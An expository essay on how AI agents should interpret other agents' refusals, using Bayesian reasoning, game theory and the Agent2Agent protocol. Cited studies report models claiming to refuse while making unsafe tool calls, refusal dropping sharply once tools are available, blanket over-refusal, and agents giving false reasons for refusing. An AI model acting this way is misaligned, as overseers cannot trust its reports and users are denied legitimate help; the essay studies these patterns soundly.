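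The motive by itself made almost no difference to the ratings. They depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations, though the style of the reply also had a large effect. Flat refusals were the least popular. Replies that gave general information without usable details lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much. These replies also contained no statement of refusal, so some participants may not have realised that the model was holding anything back.

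The study is limited as evidence about accusations. The participants were playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took it. Participants rated their frustration and distress, but not whether they felt the model suspected them. A bad reaction also isn't a sign of innocence, since participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than those with benign ones.

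Zheng and colleagues also gave the questions to nine models, with and without the motives. The models often helped when the motive was benign but held back on the same question when it was malicious. Stated intent therefore affected these refusals, as both the intent and complicity readings predict. But a user who receives only "I can't answer that" can't tell whether the model refused because of the stated intent or would have refused anyone.

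## What should one AI agent infer from another agent's refusal?

Agent B asks agent A, which manages a company's personnel records, for a list of staff, and A declines. B has also asked agent C for help. C learns of the refusal and has to decide whether to trust B. How much the refusal should lower C's trust in B depends mainly on how often A refuses honest agents.

### One refusal

Suppose 1% of the agents that ask for staff lists are malicious, so C starts with a 1% probability that B is malicious. A might be a selective refuser, which judges the requester and refuses 80% of malicious agents but 5% of benign ones. Or it might be a blanket refuser, which reacts to the content and refuses 80% of requests for staff lists, whoever sends them. The table shows what would happen if 10,000 agents asked, 100 of them malicious.

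| What C knows about A | Malicious agents refused | Benign agents refused | Share of refused agents that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is selective | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 80/575, or 13.9% |
| A is a blanket refuser | 80 of 100 | 7,920 of 9,900 | 80/8,000, or 1.0% |
| A is equally likely to be either | 80 of 100 | About 4,208 of 9,900 | 80/4,288, or 1.9% |

If agent A refuses everyone, agent C can't infer anything about agent B from A's refusal. Even if A is selective, 86% of the agents it refuses are honest.

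The last row is much lower than the midpoint of the other two, about 7.5%, because the refusal is also evidence about whether A is selective. A blanket refuser would turn away 8,000 of the 10,000 agents and a selective one only 575, so A's refusal lowers the probability that it is selective from 50% to about 7%.

The same results follow from Bayes' rule. If $M$ means that B is malicious and $R$ that A refused, then

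$$\frac{P(M\mid R)}{P(\text{not }M\mid R)}=\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(R\mid M)}{P(R\mid \text{not }M)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If A refuses selectively, the ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 16 to 99. If A is a blanket refuser, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

C can check how A treated another agent instead of guessing which kind of agent A is. If A gave the list to an unrelated agent last week, A is probably selective, and the probability that B is malicious rises from 1.9% to 4.3%. If A refused that agent too, the probability falls from 1.9% to 1.1%.

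Whether this should change C's decision depends on what B asks C for. If B asks for a meeting schedule and C's refusal threshold for that is 5%, C should help if A's refusal has raised C's estimate to 1.9%, but not if it has raised it to 13.9%. If B asks for employees' bank details and the threshold is 0.1%, C should refuse whether or not A did.

### Several refusals

C may hear that agents D and E also refused B. If all three agents are selective and decide independently, C should multiply the odds that B is malicious by 16 three times, which gives a probability of 98%. But if all three run on the same model and respond identically to the same message, their refusals count as only one, and the probability is still 14%.

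Partial dependence can make a refusal nearly as uninformative as full dependence does. Suppose D gives the same response as A 90% of the time and decides independently the other 10%. D's refusal then raises the probability from 14% to 15%, whereas a fully independent refusal would raise it to 72%.

C may also be unsure whether agents of this type are selective. If C thinks they are equally likely to be all selective or all blanket refusers, three refusals raise the probability only to 2%. Further refusals can't raise it above that, because blanket refusers would refuse an honest B just as often.

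Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on one set of questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes.

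High confidence doesn't solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they gave some of the same wrong answers and were confident in them. The sample was small, and both studies measured errors rather than refusals. But models that learned from similar examples of what to refuse could well refuse the same requests, and two different models behind the same content filter certainly could.

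One agent's refusal can also cause another's. If D refuses B only because it heard that A had, D's refusal adds no new information about B. An agent E that counts both refusals as separate evidence will be more suspicious of B than it should be, and E's own refusal will then look to C like a third piece of evidence. C should therefore ask what each agent knew when it refused, and give little weight to refusals that only followed others.

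### Refusing in words and in action

Agents often ask each other to carry out tasks rather than explain something. To supply the staff list, A would probably use a tool, such as a function that searches the personnel database. C can't assume that A refuses as often when using tools as it does in conversation.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* tested eight open models on the same harmful requests in both settings. When the models had tools and instructions to act, their refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6%, while Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 93.5% to 78.0%. Part of the drop appeared even when the models could see the tools but were told to reply in ordinary prose.

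The models still recognised harm when they had tools, since a harm direction computed from conversations could also distinguish harmful tool requests from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But with tools, a request had to register as more harmful before the models refused it. The gap in refusals was widest for the requests that registered as least harmful, and a staff list is probably nearer that end. The researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller test about disclosing private information, which is closer to the staff list. They note that wording and scoring also differed somewhat between conversations and tool use, which could explain part of the gap.

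If A is less likely to refuse when it has tools, C may be able to infer more from A's refusals and less from its help. The study varied how harmful the requests were but not who sent them, so the rates below are invented.

| | A refuses malicious agents | A refuses benign agents | Probability that B is malicious if A refuses | Probability if A helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In conversation | 80% | 40% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
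| With tools | 30% | 5% | 5.7% | 0.7% |

A may also refuse a request in conversation but act on it when given tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched versions of harmful requests, with and without tools. Of the requests that a model refused in conversation, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools. Safety reminders reduced this figure from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

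In that comparison, the refusal and the unsafe call came from separate runs, but *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found both in the same turn. Of the models' harmful tool calls, 33.6% came with a genuine written refusal. A could therefore tell B that it won't share the staff list while running the database search B asked for. If C can see a log of A's actions, it should check there whether A really refused.

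An agent that doesn't call a tool hasn't necessarily refused. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but also for only 40% of benign ones. An agent like this may be reluctant to use tools in general.

### How B may take the refusal

B knows its own intentions, so if it is honest, it only needs to work out whether A thinks it is malicious. If B concludes that A has accused it, B may stop sharing information with A, and B will then seem to A to have become uncooperative for no reason.

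States make mistakes like this. Jervis (1968) suggested in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers tend to think other states are more hostile than they are, and that a state harmed by another's action tends to assume the harm was intended. The state that acted may not notice the misunderstanding, because people who aren't hiding their intentions tend to assume those intentions are clear to others. A might likewise apply its privacy rule to B without realising that B doesn't know the rule exists.

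Jervis also thought that people overestimate how coordinated other actors are. They see a government's final decision but not the bargaining or the misunderstood instructions behind it. Similarly, if a content filter blocked A's reply, B might mistake the block for A's considered opinion.

In his wartime example, Britain and Norway detected German ships heading towards Norway, but expected them to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' initial course seemed to confirm this, but it fitted an invasion of Norway equally well. An agent that already suspects A of hostility can make the same mistake by treating a refusal as confirmation, when A would also refuse if it gave the list to nobody.

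Jervis didn't conclude that decision-makers should always correct for their suspicion. Mistaking an enemy for a friend may do more harm than an unnecessary conflict. But if B wrongly assumes that A meant no offence, the harm is usually small, since A has only withheld a list.

Psychologists call the habit of reading hostility into other people's behaviour hostile attributional bias. Dodge, Malone and colleagues studied children in nine countries and found that this bias predicted chronic aggressive behaviour, even after they controlled for earlier aggression (*Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context*, 2015). The researchers, quoted in Nature Middle East (2015), explain that the bias maintains itself because other children react badly to an aggressive child, which gives the child real evidence of hostility. In the same way, if agent B mistakes agent A's refusal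 for hostility and retaliates, and A then becomes wary, B's mistake will look correct.

An agent that misreads a refusal can also misread agents that had nothing to do with it. *Effects of anger and trigger identity on triggered displaced aggression* reports an experiment in which 85 students experienced a provocation followed by a minor annoyance, only one of the two, or neither. Hostile attribution scores averaged 21.1 among students who experienced both, 11.4 after the provocation alone, 10.8 after the annoyance alone and 9.8 after neither. After a refusal from A, an agent that behaved like these students would be prone to read an ambiguous reply from D as an insult.

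Language models may not share this bias. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked people and the model Gemma 4 12B why an employee had reported or ignored colleagues' misconduct. A wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers, depending on what the employee had done, but in at most 1% of the model's. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it was at most 7%.

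A model may be more willing to see malice in a refusal than in whistleblowing, which people generally admire. Still, the result suggests that the description of a refusal matters as much as the refusal. The log entry "A declined B's request for the staff list" doesn't mention a motive. If A writes "A had concerns about B" instead, C may readily conclude that B meant harm. If the entry mentions an old dispute between the two, B may readily conclude that A meant harm.

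### When one refusal starts a cycle

Game theorists have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how such misunderstandings develop. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Herrera and Kydd, 2023), each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 1.

Tit for tat, a well-known strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It works badly when moves can go wrong, because a single accidental defection makes the other player retaliate, which makes the first player retaliate, and the two can keep taking turns defecting.

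Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared ways to handle accidental defections. A generous player leaves some of the other player's defections unpunished. A contrite player that has defected by accident keeps cooperating when the other player retaliates. They found that generosity works very well against players that haven't adapted to such accidents, and contrition works even better against players that have.

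Contrition would help if A had refused B by mistake, say by misreading the request, and knew it. If B then withheld something in the next round, A would accept this as fair and keep cooperating. B would go back to cooperating after that one round of retaliation, which would end the dispute.

But if A declined because it doesn't give anyone the staff list, it has nothing to apologise for. B thinks A defected, while A thinks it cooperated. Herrera and Kydd call this a divergent perception. They show that contrition can't repair it, and they designed a strategy called Don't Look Back in Anger that can. The table shows how both strategies play out after A's refusal in round 2, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

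| Strategy and player | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat: B | C | C | D | C | D |
| Contrite tit for tat: A | C | C, which B sees as D | C | D | C |
| Don't Look Back in Anger: B | C | C | D | C | C |
| Don't Look Back in Anger: A | C | C, which B sees as D | C | D | C |

With the contrite strategy, B punishes A in round 3 for the refusal. A sees an unprovoked attack and punishes B in round 4. B sees its own punishment as a response to A's defection, so it punishes A again in round 5. They alternate because each believes the other started it, and while they do, each earns an average of 3.5 a round instead of the 5 they would get from cooperating.

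A player using Don't Look Back in Anger normally retaliates too, but not if it gained from its own defection in one round and lost from the other player's defection in the next. B is in that position in round 5, so it doesn't retaliate against A, and cooperation resumes without either player admitting fault. The strategy also returns to cooperation after both players defect two rounds in a row.

Random generosity can also end the cycle, but how quickly depends on the amount. If each player overlooks 5% of defections, they will retaliate 19 times on average before the cycle ends, assuming nothing else goes wrong. If they overlook a third of defections, the average is two.

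Herrera and Kydd also ran a computer tournament with a 10% chance of each kind of error. Contrite players averaged 2.17 against each other, little more than the 2 they would have got by always defecting, while players using Don't Look Back in Anger averaged 3.89. But the more forgiving strategy did worse against an opponent that always defects, scoring 1.67 compared with 1.99 for the contrite one.

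An honest B should therefore be willing to overlook a refusal and retaliate only against an agent that repeatedly exploits it. This conclusion is stronger in this game than it may be elsewhere, because mutual cooperation is worth much more than mutual defection. If B has little to gain from working with A again, it can ask someone else.

### Experiments with language-model agents

Few experiments have tested how language-model agents react to each other's refusals. The closest ones study related behaviour, and none measures how much a third agent trusts agent B after agent A has refused B's request.

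*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions they couldn't answer from the available documents, along with a search tool that could refuse. Three agents declined to answer an average of 83.7% of the questions when the tool refused, compared with 24.4% when it returned irrelevant passages. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. The tool lacked the answer, so this was inability more than refusal in the sense used here, but the result suggests that agents differ widely in how much weight they give to another system's "no".

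In one test from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters made an agent's opponent betray it. The agent retaliated, then cooperated again when the opponent made a concession. The demonstration used a single pair of moves, so it doesn't show how often agents behave this way.

Agents are more likely to forgive each other when they can exchange messages. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with different personas played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which some moves went wrong. After both players had defected, one type of agent returned to cooperation 9% of the time without messages and 22% of the time with them. The researchers attribute this to honest signals, which let an agent distinguish a mistake from an attempt to exploit it. This is an encouraging sign that giving reasons for a refusal could help,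 although the agents usually kept defecting even with messages.

An agent may have a good estimate of another's trustworthiness and still not use it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) gave negotiating agents trust scores for each other, sometimes with guidance on how to act on them. It notes that trust can improve the outcome only if agents respect their own thresholds. C could correctly estimate that B is 98% likely to be honest and still refuse its request.

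Researchers could easily test how C interprets a refusal by showing it the same request from B and the same refusal from A, and varying only whether A had also refused other agents. They could then ask C how likely B is to be malicious and compare its answers with the calculation above. If C's suspicion rose equally in both cases, C would be treating every refusal as a judgement of the requester.

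### Whether a refusal can carry a reason

Agents built by different companies need a common format for requests and replies. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines one such format, an open standard introduced by Google that lets agents work together without access to each other's internal state. If agent A refuses a request from agent B under this protocol, B therefore can't inspect A's activations or private reasoning and has to rely on what A sends.

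Agent2Agent gives each task a state, which can be "rejected". According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, an agent may use this state when it receives a task or later, once it has determined that it "can't or won't proceed". A separate state, "failed", covers tasks that end in an error. From "rejected" alone, another agent therefore can't tell whether the first was unable or unwilling to proceed, let alone whether it suspected the requester or was being cautious about the content.

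Agent A can give its reason for refusing in the task's status. HexDocs' *A2A.Task.Status*, which documents a software library for the protocol, says that a status contains a state, a timestamp and an optional message. A should include its explanation when it rejects the task, because Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* says that agents can't subscribe to updates on a task once it has reached a final state such as "rejected".

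Two other states can prevent a misunderstanding even if A gives no explanation. "Authentication required" means B needs to prove its identity or permissions, and "input required" means A needs more information. If A would give the staff list to an agent with a manager's approval, either state is better than a rejection because it gives an honest B something to do and shows that A hasn't reached a final judgement.

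A stated reason would also help C if it is true. Suppose A says that it doesn't give staff lists to anyone. If only blanket refusers say this, C can return its estimate of the probability that B is malicious to 1%. But a selective refuser might say the same thing to avoid offending B. If blanket refusers always give this reason and selective refusers give it half the time, the probability is 1.4%. If selective refusers always give it too, the probability is 1.9%, the same as without a reason. So in this example, C would underestimate the probability by less than one percentage point if it believed a polite excuse.

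False accusations weaken the evidence more. Suppose C knows that A is normally selective, and A says it refused because B seemed malicious. If C takes this at face value, the probability that B is malicious rises to 14%. But if 5% of agents in A's position would refuse and accuse anyone who asked, perhaps because they compete with B for work, the probability is only about 8%. C should give even less weight to an accuser with something to gain, and should want to see the evidence instead of relying on the accuser's judgment.

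An agent can give a false reason for refusing without intending to mislead, since models don't always report what caused their refusals. This is another reason why the most useful explanations are ones that other agents can check. If A cites a rule against sharing staff lists, C can look for the rule in A's published policy or find out whether A has shared the list with anyone else. If A says that B lacks approval, B can get the approval and ask again. If A still refuses, the missing approval wasn't the whole reason.

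Detailed reasons can also help a malicious B. If A explains that the request looked suspicious because it came from an outside address and asked for home telephone numbers, B learns to change both. A can avoid most of this by naming the type of reason, such as a rule about the content or a missing permission, without revealing what made A suspicious. An honest B only needs to know whether the refusal was about B and whether anything would change it.
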